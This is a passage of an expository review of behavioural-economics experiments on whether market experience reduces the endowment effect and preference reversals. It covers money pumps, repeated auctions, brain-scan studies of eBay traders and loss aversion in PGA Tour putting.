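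Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, repeated the training but still found a gap for both mugs and USB sticks, even among subjects who had made no dominated choices during practice. A dominated choice is one that could only leave the subject worse off than another option, such as bidding $3 for a ticket that pays $2 for certain. Subjects who avoided these choices seem to have understood the procedure, so misunderstanding does not explain their gap. Two research teams have found that training removes the gap for mugs and one has found that it does not, so the effect of training remains unsettled.

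Swaps involve no prices, so people cannot misunderstand how to name a price. Plott and Zeiler argue that other features of the procedure discourage people from swapping. An experimenter who hands someone a mug may seem to be recommending it, or giving a present that would be rude to return. When they removed such features, the reluctance to swap disappeared, even though people still owned the goods.

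A much larger experiment at the University of Bonn suggests that these features are not the only cause. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) designed the procedure in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* with Plott and Zeiler's objections in mind. Students found an item in a private cubicle, so nobody handed it to them, and they made one anonymous decision on a computer. Of 421 students who could freely swap their item for another, only 38% did.

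If Plott and Zeiler were entirely right, traders would learn from experience how a procedure works, and that knowledge would help them with any good they priced or swapped under the same rules. But the sportscard dealers had no special practice with random prices. At most, they had learned not to treat every question about price as the start of a negotiation.

### Prices and bad deals

Dealers also know what things sell for. Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, argue that owners ask for high prices more to avoid a bad deal than to avoid losing the item. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to its owner and costs $6 in the shops. She would benefit from selling at any price between $3 and $6, but would feel she was selling too cheaply. A buyer who also values it at $3 would not feel that $3 was a bad deal, because it is well below the shop price. This situation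 is common because most people would not buy most products at their usual price.

In Weaver and Frederick's first experiment, 125 people picked their favourite from four kinds of boxed sweets. Some received a box and named a selling price, while others named a buying price. When told that a local cinema charged $4.00 a box, owners asked for $2.88 on average and buyers offered $1.54. When told instead that a Target store charged $1.49, owners asked for $1.58 and buyers offered $1.20, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the change came from the owners. A second experiment, with 155 people, used price stickers on mechanical pencils. Owners asked more than twice what buyers offered when the sticker said $2.29 ($1.51 against 68 cents), but slightly less than buyers offered when it said 79 cents.

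The theory also implies that a very low reference price should create a gap between selling and buying prices, because buyers who feel they are overpaying will offer less. Weaver and Frederick tested this with a ticket that had a one in three chance of winning $2.50. Selling prices were roughly double buying prices in a group reminded that the ticket would probably be worth nothing and in another reminded that they could win as much as $2.50. The two prices were almost equal in a third group, which was told that such tickets pay 83 cents on average.

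These results fit poorly with the idea that experience works by teaching people prices. Both prices for the sweets were true, but the gap between owners' and buyers' valuations was wider when they learned the cinema's price than when they learned the store's. The reference-price theory predicts that a mug owner who learns her mug costs more than she thought will ask for more. A dealer is different because he can sell his stock for roughly the market price whenever he likes. A card that sells for $20 is worth about $20 to him even if he dislikes it, so his valuation matches the reference price and the gap closes. He has no such advantage with a good he could not easily resell. The theory also explains less about swaps between two goods that cost about the same, since neither side is getting a bad deal.

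### Less distress at selling

Experience might instead change how it feels to give something up, which is separate from hesitancy about trading. An experiment in China suggests that both contribute to the endowment effect. In *The art of the deal*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 64 people decide on many offers to buy or sell lottery tickets, and recorded their choices, their response times and where they looked. They then fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until there is enough to decide. People started out closer to refusing a trade than to accepting it, whether buying or selling, and gave the ticket about a quarter more weight when selling than when buying. Leaving out either bias made the model fit the data worse. Less uncertainty about trading should mainly affect the starting point, while less distress at giving up the ticket should affect the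 extra weight sellers give it. Running the same task with novices and dealers would show which of the two differs.

The direct evidence on distress comes from brain scans. *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2016) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The study focused on the anterior insula, which earlier studies had linked to pain, negative emotions and the anticipation of losses.

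Their first experiment compared 18 experienced eBay traders with 12 inexperienced ones. Each person lay in a scanner and moved a slider between $0 and $50 to price products such as headphones and an electric toothbrush. For the selling task, they held wooden blocks and imagined they were the products. The experienced traders showed a smaller endowment effect and, while selling, less activity in the right anterior insula. The groups did not differ in activity in regions associated with how much people like a product, such as the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced traders differ mainly in having clearer tastes, although a comparison of 30 people could easily miss a real difference.

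Experienced traders may have had less insula activity even before they began trading, so the second experiment gave novices trading experience. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Experience Buying and Selling Reduces Financially Costly Biases* that researchers recruited 15 inexperienced traders from antique markets in Chicago, scanned their brains, and gave them a bag of items to sell on eBay. Participants earned a ticket in a $1,000 lottery when they listed or sold an item. Two months later, they showed a smaller endowment effect and less insula activity. Howard Nusbaum, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago's *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* that about 20 trades were enough to produce these changes.

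Accounts of this second experiment do not describe a comparison group that went through both scans without trading in between. Without one, the change could have causes other than trading. A scanner is noisy and unfamiliar at first, so people are likely to be more relaxed the second time. The participants had also done the pricing task before, and they may have guessed from the lottery tickets what the researchers wanted, as at the sportscard show.

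Even if trading did reduce insula activity, that would not prove it made selling less painful. The anterior insula also responds to risk, uncertainty and anything that demands attention, so a trader who has stopped worrying about whether a deal is safe might have the same scan as one who has stopped minding the loss. Tong and colleagues report that insula activity statistically accounts for part of the link between experience and the endowment effect, but this correlation does not show which came first. People who have decided for some other reason to accept less for an item may feel less conflict about selling it as a result.

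The scans also cannot rule out the possibility that experienced traders dislike losses as much as anyone but no longer regard a sale as a loss.

### Expecting to trade things on

Whether something counts as a loss depends on what a person compares it with. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare outcomes with what they expected, which may differ from what they own. On this account, someone who expected to keep a card feels a loss when she sells it, but a dealer who bought it to resell does not, because he never expected to keep it.

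Goette and colleagues set out the model in a simple form. A person gets the ordinary value *m* of whatever she ends up with, plus a gain or loss for each good according to how *m* differs from the expected value *r*:

μ(*m* − *r*) = η(*m* − *r*) if *m* is at least *r*, and ηλ(*m* − *r*) if *m* is less than *r*

Here η is the importance of gains and losses in general, and λ is the extra weight of losses. Suppose η is 1, λ is 2, and owning a card is worth $10 to both a collector and a dealer.

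The collector expects to keep her card, which is worth $10 to her. If she sells it for *p* dollars, she gains *p* in money and another *p* from the pleasant surprise, but she loses the card, and that loss of 10 counts double. Her total is 2*p* − 20. If she keeps the card, her total is 10, so she sells only for more than $15.

The dealer expects to sell his card for *p*. If he sells it, he gets *p*, as he expected. If he keeps it, he has a card worth 10 and an unexpected gain of 10, but he also loses the money he was counting on, which he feels as a loss of 2*p*. Keeping the card is therefore worth 20 − 2*p* to him, so he sells whenever *p* is above about $6.67.

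The dealer and the collector have identical tastes and are equally loss-averse. Only their plans differ, which is why the dealer sells at $10 and the collector refuses. If market experience works in this way, it changes traders' behavior but not their loss aversion. Nor does it make them coherent in general, because the price they will accept still depends on what they had expected to happen. If the dealer had a card that he planned to hang on his own wall, he should ask for $15, as the collector does.

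List's data provide some evidence against this explanation. Nearly everyone in his experiments with the Ripken ticket stubs said they planned to keep the stub, yet the gap between WTA and WTP was still smaller for experienced people. But people's stated plans may not capture their expectations. A frequent trader may intend to keep a stub and still assume, from habit, that he might part with anything in his collection for the right offer.

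Goette and colleagues tested the model itself with 1,024 students in Bonn. They first gave each student one of two items, such as a USB stick or a set of pens, then asked students how much they liked each item, how much they wanted it, and which one they would choose. On average, students favoured the item they had been given, but about a quarter favoured the other one on all three questions. From these answers, the researchers estimated that 38% of students were "gain-loving", meaning they weighted gains more heavily than losses of the same size (λ less than 1).

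The students then received a new item from a different pair and decided whether to swap it. One group made an ordinary choice, while in the other, students who tried to keep their item had a 50% chance of having to exchange it anyway. Forced trading in Martinique came before the test and was meant to teach people something, whereas the threat of a forced exchange in Bonn was meant to change what students expected when they decided. A loss-averse student who tries to keep her item risks losing it, and she can avoid that risk by agreeing to swap. A gain-loving student has a reason to try to keep hers, because she enjoys the chance of a gain more than she minds the chance of a loss.

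On average, the threat lowered the trade rate by only 0.4 percentage points, because two groups of students responded in opposite ways. Loss-averse students became more willing to swap and gain-loving students less willing, as the model predicts. Students' first-stage answers also predicted how they treated a completely different pair of goods, which they should not have done if the "gain-loving" students had simply happened to prefer the item they were not given in the first stage.

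The experiment supports the idea that expectations affect what people regard as a loss, though it did not involve experienced traders. It also makes selection a more plausible explanation of the differences between traders and other people. If more than a third of people have no aversion to losses before they start trading, a market could end up with dealers who part with things easily just by attracting such people or driving out the others. A study that reports only average trade rates cannot tell whether different people are trading or the same people feel differently about losses. It may also miss the effects of experience if some people become more averse to losses and others less. Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring each person's attitude to losses before giving them trading experience, and again afterwards with goods they intend to keep.

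## Preference reversals under financial penalties and repeated markets

Preference reversals allow more feedback than the endowment effect does, because an experimenter who spots one can use it to take the person's money. Several economists have done this to see whether an obvious loss makes people consistent. Others have asked people to price the same gambles repeatedly in auctions, where the feedback is weaker but closer to what ordinary markets provide.

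### How the money pump works

Experimenters usually study preference reversals with gambles, because they can make two gambles almost equal in value and still very different in character. Kim and Hoffman's two bets are the classic pair. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are

safe bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 = $139/36 ≈ $3.86

long shot: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 = $138.50/36 ≈ $3.85

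The difference is about 1.4 cents. A cautious person might choose the safe bet and an adventurous person the long shot. Either can be coherent as long as their prices match their choice.

Suppose that Anna prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6, and that she has agreed to buy or sell at those prices. An experimenter who owns both bets can then make three trades with her:

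1. He sells her the long shot for $6.
2. He offers her the safe bet in exchange for the long shot, and she accepts because she prefers it.
3. He buys the safe bet back for $4.

He has both bets again, Anna is $2 poorer, and nobody has spun a wheel. He can repeat the trades for as long as she sticks to her answers. (Four dollars is the most the safe bet can ever pay, so her price for it is already generous, but any price below $6 would leave her open to the same trades.)

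The money pump assumes that Anna must buy as well as sell at the prices she states. But most experimenters ask only for selling prices, and Anna might demand $6 to sell the long shot but pay no more than $3.50 to buy it. She would then refuse the first trade. The pump works only if she will pay more for the long shot than she would accept for the safe bet, so a large enough endowment effect can protect people from losing money on their preference reversals.

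### From the laboratory to the casino

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's choices between gambles depend mostly on the odds, while the prices they set depend mostly on the amount they could win. To make these tendencies conflict, they paired safe bets with long shots that offered larger prizes. In the first experiment in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 male students chose between imaginary bets and later named selling prices for them. Of these, 127 set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Researchers call this a standard reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made one.

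Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who name a price for a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. The long shot needs a much bigger adjustment than the safe bet, so it ends up overpriced. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets fits this explanation. The more the long shot could lose relative to the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes was correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03).

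Lichtenstein and Slovic then gave 14 students long individual instructions, put real money at stake and asked for every choice and price three times, reminding the students of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed these eleven and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit them with a money pump. The other two refused, insisting their answers reflected how they really felt. One student said he had used one model for pricing and another for choosing, and that both were sound enough for betting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these students had one true preference to discover, although none of them had yet lost money by being inconsistent.

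The next experiment took place on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game with a roulette wheel and people played with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games by 44 people, seven of whom were Las Vegas dealers. Players first chose between bets and played their choices, then priced every bet separately. Among bets that were favourable on average, players chose the safe bet 229 times but gave the long shot a higher price in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the long shot, they gave the safe bet a higher price in only 25 of 255 cases.

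The players also faced unfavourable bets. If people start from the largest amount at stake when they price a bet, they should overestimate how bad an unfavourable long shot is. They should then sometimes choose it over the safe bet but offer more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safe bet. Players did this in 85 of the 112 cases where they chose the long shot. A habit of asking high prices, or a wish to keep bets in order to play them, would have made this result less likely. But this part of the evidence is weaker because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the answers on unfavourable bets, where players had priced one bet in the pair as good and the other as bad.

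Familiarity with gambling evidently did not protect these players. But the stakes were modest. Nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, although one player lost $82.75. Players who reversed their preferences also faced no penalty and had no reason to notice.

Economists were reluctant to believe these findings. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of those paid a flat $7 reversed, compared with 70% of those who could play or sell the bets for real money. Grether and Plott also suspected that the words "selling price" made people haggle, so they asked others for the exact sum they would find just as attractive as the bet. Reversals were about as common as before. Plott, who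 later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, had helped to show that the anomaly was robust.

Real money probably did not strengthen preference reversals, though it did not remove them. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that whether money made people less consistent depends on how reversals are counted. Standard reversals rose from 56% to 70% of safe-bet choices because fewer people chose the safe bet when playing for money, while the number of reversals stayed similar. As a share of all decisions, standard reversals fell slightly, from 29% to 26%, and opposite reversals rose from 6% to 8%.

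These experiments also gave people very little reason to change. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated in 1994 that an inconsistent answer cost about 12 cents if the decision counted, but only about 0.6 cents on average, because each decision had a 1 in 18 chance of counting. Braga thinks the true cost could be several times higher, since it depends on what the long shot is worth to a person, which nobody can observe. But he doubts that people noticed the cost. The early experiments therefore establish that people reverse when they have had little feedback, but provide much less evidence about what people do after a lot of feedback.

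One exception involves people who knew finance and had real money at stake. Peter Bohm offered Swedish finance students 1,000 kronor in three months or 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher, depending on the group, and bank employees did no better than students. When 32 students bid real money, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher, and 18% of those who chose the later payment priced the earlier one higher. As Braga notes, Bohm did not test novices with real payments, so it is unclear whether the students' finance training mattered. The sample was also so small that both real-money percentages represent only a few people.

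### Charging people for their reversals

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran a real money pump on experimental subjects in 1985. The subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced each bet, then repeated both tasks. In one version, the experimenters ran the pump on each person once for every reversal. Braga reports that reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60 between the two runs in this version, and from 1.89 to 1.68 in a version without the pump. He concludes that people become less inconsistent after being exploited. But the two groups ended with almost the same number of reversals per person, so much of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point.

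Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) got much stronger results using only the money pump. In the design, as Braga describes it, 83 people saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade their answers implied. If their answers were consistent, they moved on to the next pair. Otherwise, the experimenters took money from them through one round of trades like Anna's and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent.

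In the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of only 1.7 rounds of losses. The table separates people who had already lost money in an earlier pair from those who had not.

| Share who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already lost money | – | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Had not yet lost money | 29 of 83 (35%) | 11 of 54 (20%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

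Reversals fell among people who had never lost money partly because those most prone to reversals had already left that group. This selection cannot explain the fall among people who had lost money. They had been more inconsistent, yet by the third pair only 1 of 40 reversed, compared with 6 of 43 among the others. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine if the two groups were equally prone to reversals, but the penalised group started out more prone. One or two losses seem to have been enough to change how people answered.

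It is less clear that they had learned what they preferred, because they could learn from the pump only that two of their answers disagreed, not which one was wrong. Nobody in this experiment played a bet, so liking the safe bet or the long shot made no difference to anyone's earnings. The penalty depended only on whether the higher price went with the preferred bet. Anna could have avoided it by cutting her price for the long shot to $3, by saying that she preferred the long shot, or by pricing the safe bet at $10 and the long shot at $9. The last pair of prices is absurd, because the safe bet never pays more than $4, but she would still have avoided the penalty.

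A person could therefore pass the test by deciding which bet to pick and then giving it the higher number. This rule makes answers consistent whatever the person wants, and people could work it out after about one loss. People who had instead discovered a preference should also follow it when they face a different kind of question about the same bets, such as a choice between the long shot and $5 in cash.

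Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used questions of this kind in 1990 with people who had not been penalised. They took 620 cases in which someone had chosen the safe bet over the long shot but priced the long shot above some sum of money and the safe bet below it. In about two thirds of these cases, the person preferred the money to either bet, despite having priced the long shot higher. The usual error was therefore overpricing the long shot. If the money pump had taught people their preferences, it should mostly have lowered this price to what the bet was really worth to them, not merely put the two prices in the right order.

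Loomes and colleagues doubt that the lesson applies much to ordinary markets. Outside the laboratory, people mostly encounter money pumps as confidence tricks, and they protect themselves with habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers, which work whether or not their preferences are consistent. Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices in financial markets, but a shopper who overvalues something rarely meets anyone who sells it to her and buys it back for less within minutes. The difference between having coherent preferences and avoiding one punishable pattern of choices also matters for money-pump arguments about AI.

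### Five rounds of an auction

Auctions come closer to everyday trading because they don't penalise inconsistency as such. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), groups of five people each owned a bet and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. The person who asked least sold their bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four played theirs. Each group repeated this five times for each of two bets, seeing the results as they went, and afterwards each person chose between the bets. Other people also priced each bet five times, but against a randomly drawn price instead of other sellers. The table shows Braga's summary of the results for people whose earnings depended on their decisions.

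| | Standard reversals, first to fifth price | Opposite reversals, first to fifth price |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 75% to 28% of those who chose the safe bet | 8% to 33% of those who chose the long shot |
| Random price | 73% to 40% of those who chose the safe bet | 11% to 0% of those who chose the long shot |

After five auctions the two kinds of reversal were about equally common, as one would expect from careless mistakes. Plott used this result to illustrate his hypothesis, and wrote that preference reversal "goes away with experience in a market setting".

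This reading is too generous, because a more even balance between the two kinds of reversal doesn't make people's choices consistent. The percentages for the auction come from 60 choices, 36 of them for the safe bet. They imply that standard reversals fell from 27 to 10 while opposite reversals rose from 2 to 8. People were still inconsistent in 18 of the 60 cases, down from 29 at the start. If they had been correcting errors, both kinds of reversal should have become rarer. The numbers are small, though, and the few extra opposite reversals might be luck.

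One could still defend Plott by arguing that the remaining reversals were noise around stable preferences. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga examines a model in which each person has several possible rankings of the bets and acts on one of them at random each time. He finds that such a model can reproduce the lopsided pattern of the early experiments only with assumptions about people's tastes that are hard to justify, but can explain the balanced pattern after repetition much more easily. Behaviour in the later rounds is therefore compatible with noisy but stable preferences, while something besides noise affected behaviour in the early ones. The model does not explain how people moved from the first pattern to the second.

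The experience of losing may partly explain why standard reversals fell. In every auction, four out of five people played their bet, and the long shot loses about 70% of the time. Braga reports that the size of the possible loss did not affect people's first asking prices but did affect later ones. In the random-price version, people sold their bets more often and so had fewer chances to lose, which could explain why standard reversals fell less there. If so, people were really learning what it is like to own a long shot, and they could have learned this without a market.

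Cox and Grether also found that people's asking prices followed the market price from earlier rounds. That points to shaping rather than discovery.

### Drifting towards the market price

A small example shows how shaping could produce Cox and Grether's results. Suppose five people ask $2, $3, $5, $7 and $9 for the long shot. The second-lowest ask, $3, sets the market price. For the safe bet, whose value leaves less room for disagreement, they ask $3.40, $3.50, $3.60, $3.70 and $3.80, so the market price is $3.50. The three people who ask $5, $7 and $9 for the long shot all price it above the safe bet.

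Now suppose that after each round everyone moves halfway from their last asking price towards the market price. By the fifth round, those three people want only $3.13, $3.25 and $3.38 for the long shot, while everyone wants about $3.50 for the safe bet, so all five price the safe bet higher. Anyone who chooses the safe bet looks coherent, and anyone who chooses the long shot makes the opposite reversal. Standard reversals have disappeared and opposite ones have appeared, as began to happen in Cox and Grether's auctions, even though nobody in the example has learned how much they like either gamble.

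The result depends on the experimenters' arbitrary choice of pricing rule. If the second-highest ask had set the price, the market price of the long shot would have been $7, and the same habit of following the price would have led all five people to value the long shot more than the safe bet. Under either rule, prices would have settled and moved closer together, as we might expect if people were learning what each bet is worth to them. But their preferences cannot depend on which bidder sets the price, so stated values that do depend on it do not reflect those preferences.

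Knetsch, Tang and Thaler tested the endowment effect in repeated auctions for coffee mugs in 2001, as described by Loomes and colleagues. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest ask out of ten set the price, buyers offered more over time and sellers demanded less, so the endowment effect seemed to fade. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set the price, buyers offered less over time and sellers demanded more. The gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) therefore grew under the second rule, even though participants under both rules had the same amount of practice with the same kind of good.

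The strength of shaping seems to vary. List and Jason Shogren (1999) found only a small effect in auctions for sandwiches that carried different risks of food poisoning, and none when people had fuller information about what they were buying. This is consistent with people relying on the market price when they are unsure of their own values. If so, experienced dealers who know their goods well might be less susceptible than people pricing an unfamiliar gamble.

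In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found direct evidence of shaping in auctions for lotteries. They designed a later experiment to separate shaping from the correction of costly mistakes. In it, 175 students at the University of East Anglia traded two bets in groups of five or seven. The long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18, and the safe bet had an 81% chance of paying £4. Students bought and sold each bet in six rounds of auctions, then chose between the two. Nobody played a bet until the session was over, so any learning had to come from the auction itself.

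The design controlled for shaping in two ways. First, the median bid or ask set the price, so people who followed the price would be pulled towards the middle of the group in both buying and selling auctions. Second, the researchers looked separately at the traders who had set the price. Shaping should not change these traders' bids or asks, which already equal the market price. But correcting mistakes should affect them most, because a small error decides whether they trade. If people learn their preferences through markets, the prices themselves should become free of anomalies.

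The gap between selling and buying prices shrank, as the teaching account predicts. Among the traders who set the price, sellers at first wanted £1.65 more for the long shot than buyers would pay, but by the sixth round the difference was 20 pence and no longer statistically significant. Across all 175 students, the gap fell from £1.46 to 53 pence. This is some of the best evidence that a market can reduce this anomaly without shaping.

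Preference reversals hardly changed. In the first round, 49 students made standard reversals and 10 made opposite ones when reversals were measured by selling prices. In the sixth round, 42 made standard reversals and 19 made opposite ones, so the pattern was less lopsided, but the total had risen from 59 to 61. When reversals were measured by buying prices, 39 students made standard reversals and 10 made opposite ones in the first round, compared with 41 and 12 in the last. Students whose bids or asks were close to the market price did no better than the rest. There were only 33 trading groups, so the market prices themselves showed too few reversals for a useful test.

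The students priced each bet six times but chose between them only once. Loomes and colleagues think that practice at choosing would have led to more standard reversals if the prices had stayed the same. In other experiments, people who choose between gambles many times become more cautious, so more of the students would have chosen the safe bet. After six rounds, students still valued the long shot at more than its average payout of £3.42, whether they were buying or selling. Most people are too cautious to choose a risky bet over a sure sum larger than its average payout, so the fault is probably in the prices.

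Loomes and colleagues suggest that students could learn from the auctions that haggling gains them nothing and that parting with a bet is ordinary. Both lessons would bring selling and buying prices together, but neither would show students that they had put too much weight on an £18 prize. A student who overvalues the long shot equally as a seller and as a buyer has no gap between the two prices, and nothing in the auction reveals the mistake. The effect of arbitrary suggestions seems to survive in a similar way. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that an irrelevant number can influence what people say a good is worth, and that this influence persists in repeated markets.

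The strongest challenge to the discovered preference hypothesis comes from evidence on longer market exposure. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that some exposure eliminated the usual preference reversal, but continued exposure produced the opposite reversal, in which people who chose the long shot tended to price the safe bet higher. According to Kim and Hoffman, this happened because people priced the long shot too low after seeing gambles played out, perhaps because losing hurts more on a bet one owns.

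If experience had been leading people to preferences they already had, their prices for the long shot should have stopped falling once they matched those preferences. That they kept falling suggests that something else, such as bad memories of losing or a tendency to follow the market price, was lowering them all along. An experimenter who ended the session when the two kinds of reversal were equally common might conclude that people had become coherent. Cox and Grether's fifth round may have been such a moment, since opposite reversals had by then become slightly more common than standard ones as a share of the relevant choices.

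### Watching gambles before choosing

If losing on a bet distorts its price, people might learn more from watching bets they have no stake in. To test this, Kim and Hoffman played each bet ten times in front of 42 students by drawing numbered balls from a bingo cage. The students wrote down the results before making any decisions. Another 35 students made their decisions without watching the bets first.

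Of the 30 students who watched the draws and then chose the safe bet, 7 priced the long shot higher, compared with 9 of 20 in the control group. If we leave out people who gave both bets the same price, as Kim and Hoffman do, standard reversals fell from 56% to 27%. Opposite reversals did not increase, so watching did not create the new anomaly that Braga and colleagues found. But standard reversals remained more common than opposite ones. With so few students, a fall this large would also happen by chance about one time in ten.

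Kim and Hoffman think the students had been worrying too much about the safe bet's 1 in 36 chance of losing a dollar, and that the draws showed them how small this risk was. But ten draws are too few to give a good sense of it. There is a 75% chance that none of them shows a loss, in which case the students would have seen the bet win every time.

The prices are a bigger problem for this explanation. Students who had watched the draws and chosen the safe bet wanted an average of $5.16 for it, compared with $3.94 in the control group. Their average price for the long shot was $4.41, so their prices agreed with their choices. But the safe bet never pays more than $4, so it makes no sense to turn down $5 for it, however little someone worries about losing. Kim and Hoffman recorded some confused answers at the maximum of $9.99, which may have inflated the average, although they report that excluding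 the confused students does not change their general findings. At least some of the improvement seems to have come from students who overpriced the safe bet enough to match their overpricing of the long shot.

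## Professionals whose anomalies persist

Most people became consistent after losing to a money pump once or twice, but preference reversals stayed almost as common as before in repeated auctions, where people did not lose money for being inconsistent. If the kind of feedback matters this much, a long career may not make someone's choices coherent, even when a lot of money is at stake. Professional golfers, futures traders and fund managers provide a test because they have had years of practice and strong reasons to learn from it.

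### When practice corrects a judgment

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get accurate feedback on their judgments, soon enough and often enough to learn from it. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, so practice can leave an error in place or strengthen it. Suppose a recruiter rejects everyone who went to an unfashionable university. She sees how well the people she hires do, but never finds out how the others would have done. After twenty years, she may be very confident and still have seen no reason to drop the rule.

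Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied how experienced people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on two things. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted. An environment can be regular and still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where good play reliably improves a player's chances. *Expertise*, a set of lecture notes on their argument, gives the stock market as an example of an irregular environment, because prices should already reflect whatever the public knows.

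Kahneman and Klein were writing about accurate judgment, which is different from coherence. A poker player may estimate the odds well and still hate losing $100 more than she enjoys winning it. For practice to remove a choice anomaly, the feedback has to expose the anomaly itself. It should be frequent and prompt, people should be able to tell that their decision caused the result, and they should lose something if they ignore it. The money pump met all these conditions. Most jobs meet some of them, and what usually matters most is whether people can trace a bad result back to the anomaly.

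### Golfers putting for par

Golf seems like a kind environment. A professional hits thousands of putts a year and sees within seconds whether each one has gone in.

On the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, players compete to take the fewest strokes over 72 holes. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional usually needs. A birdie is one stroke under par, and a bogey is one stroke over. Par has no effect on who wins, and missing a putt adds one stroke to the total whether the putt is for birdie or par, so a player should try equally hard to make both.

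Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analysed 2.5 million putts by 421 players between 2004 and 2009, using laser measurements of the ball's position. They found 2,828 pairs of putts, one for par and one for birdie, taken within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round. Players made 88.0% of the par putts but only 83.5% of the birdie putts.

Loss aversion could explain the gap if golfers judge each hole separately and treat par as the reference point. Missing a birdie putt then means forgoing a one-stroke gain, while missing a par putt means a one-stroke loss, which counts λ times as much. Concentrating is tiring, so a player adds effort only as long as it seems worthwhile. If λ is greater than 1, he puts more effort into the par putt.

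A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a player putting for par has often putted once on that green already and knows more about its slope. When Pope and Schweitzer controlled for earlier putts in the full data, the gap fell from 3.6 percentage points to 2.6. It was 0.6 to 0.8 points in analyses designed to exclude what players might learn from watching their previous shot land. The gap was statistically significant in all these analyses, but its size is uncertain.

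The gap also shrank during a tournament, from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth. Weaker players leave after the second round, but the gap also shrank among those who played all four. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that par matters less to players once they start watching their rivals' scores. The decline is hard to explain if birdie putts are simply more difficult, and it suggests that the anomaly depends on what players compare themselves with.

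By the study's estimates, 94% of players made birdie putts less often than comparable par putts, and the size of this gap was unrelated to their world ranking. The anomaly therefore persists at the top of the sport. But all of these players were elite professionals, and ranking measures skill rather than experience, so the results do not show whether amateurs have a larger gap. Practice may have reduced the gap without removing it.

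The anomaly appears to be expensive. Pope and Schweitzer estimate that players would save more than one stroke per tournament if they made birdie putts as often as comparable par putts. One stroke fewer in each tournament would have earned the top 20 players of 2007 an extra $640,000 each on average, if their rivals' scores had stayed the same. The true cost is probably lower, because golfers may have limited concentration. If so, concentrating more on birdie putts would make them miss more par putts.

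One possible reason golfers haven't learned, despite quick feedback and large financial losses, is that a player can learn very little from a missed putt about whether par affected his concentration. He may have misread the slope or been unlucky. Suppose he makes 88% of his par putts and 85% of his birdie putts from the same distance. He would need about 2,000 of each for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A player who completes all four rounds attempts about 45 birdie putts per tournament, from all sorts of distances. Golfers therefore get excellent feedback for learning to putt, but it is almost useless for noticing this anomaly. This explanation fits the findings, but Pope and Schweitzer did not vary the feedback golfers received, so they did not test it.

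Some players may not want to change. Tiger Woods said in 2007 that making a big par putt mattered more to him than making a birdie putt. He explained, "You don't ever want to drop a shot." If he minds a bogey for its own sake, his extra effort on par putts reflects what he wants, even though it may add strokes to his score.

### Traders who see results too often

Feedback can also be frequent and clear without teaching anything useful. An experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade tested professionals for myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging investments over short periods. A loss-averse investor who checks a volatile investment every day will see more losses than a loss-averse investor who checks it once a year, and so will find it less attractive.

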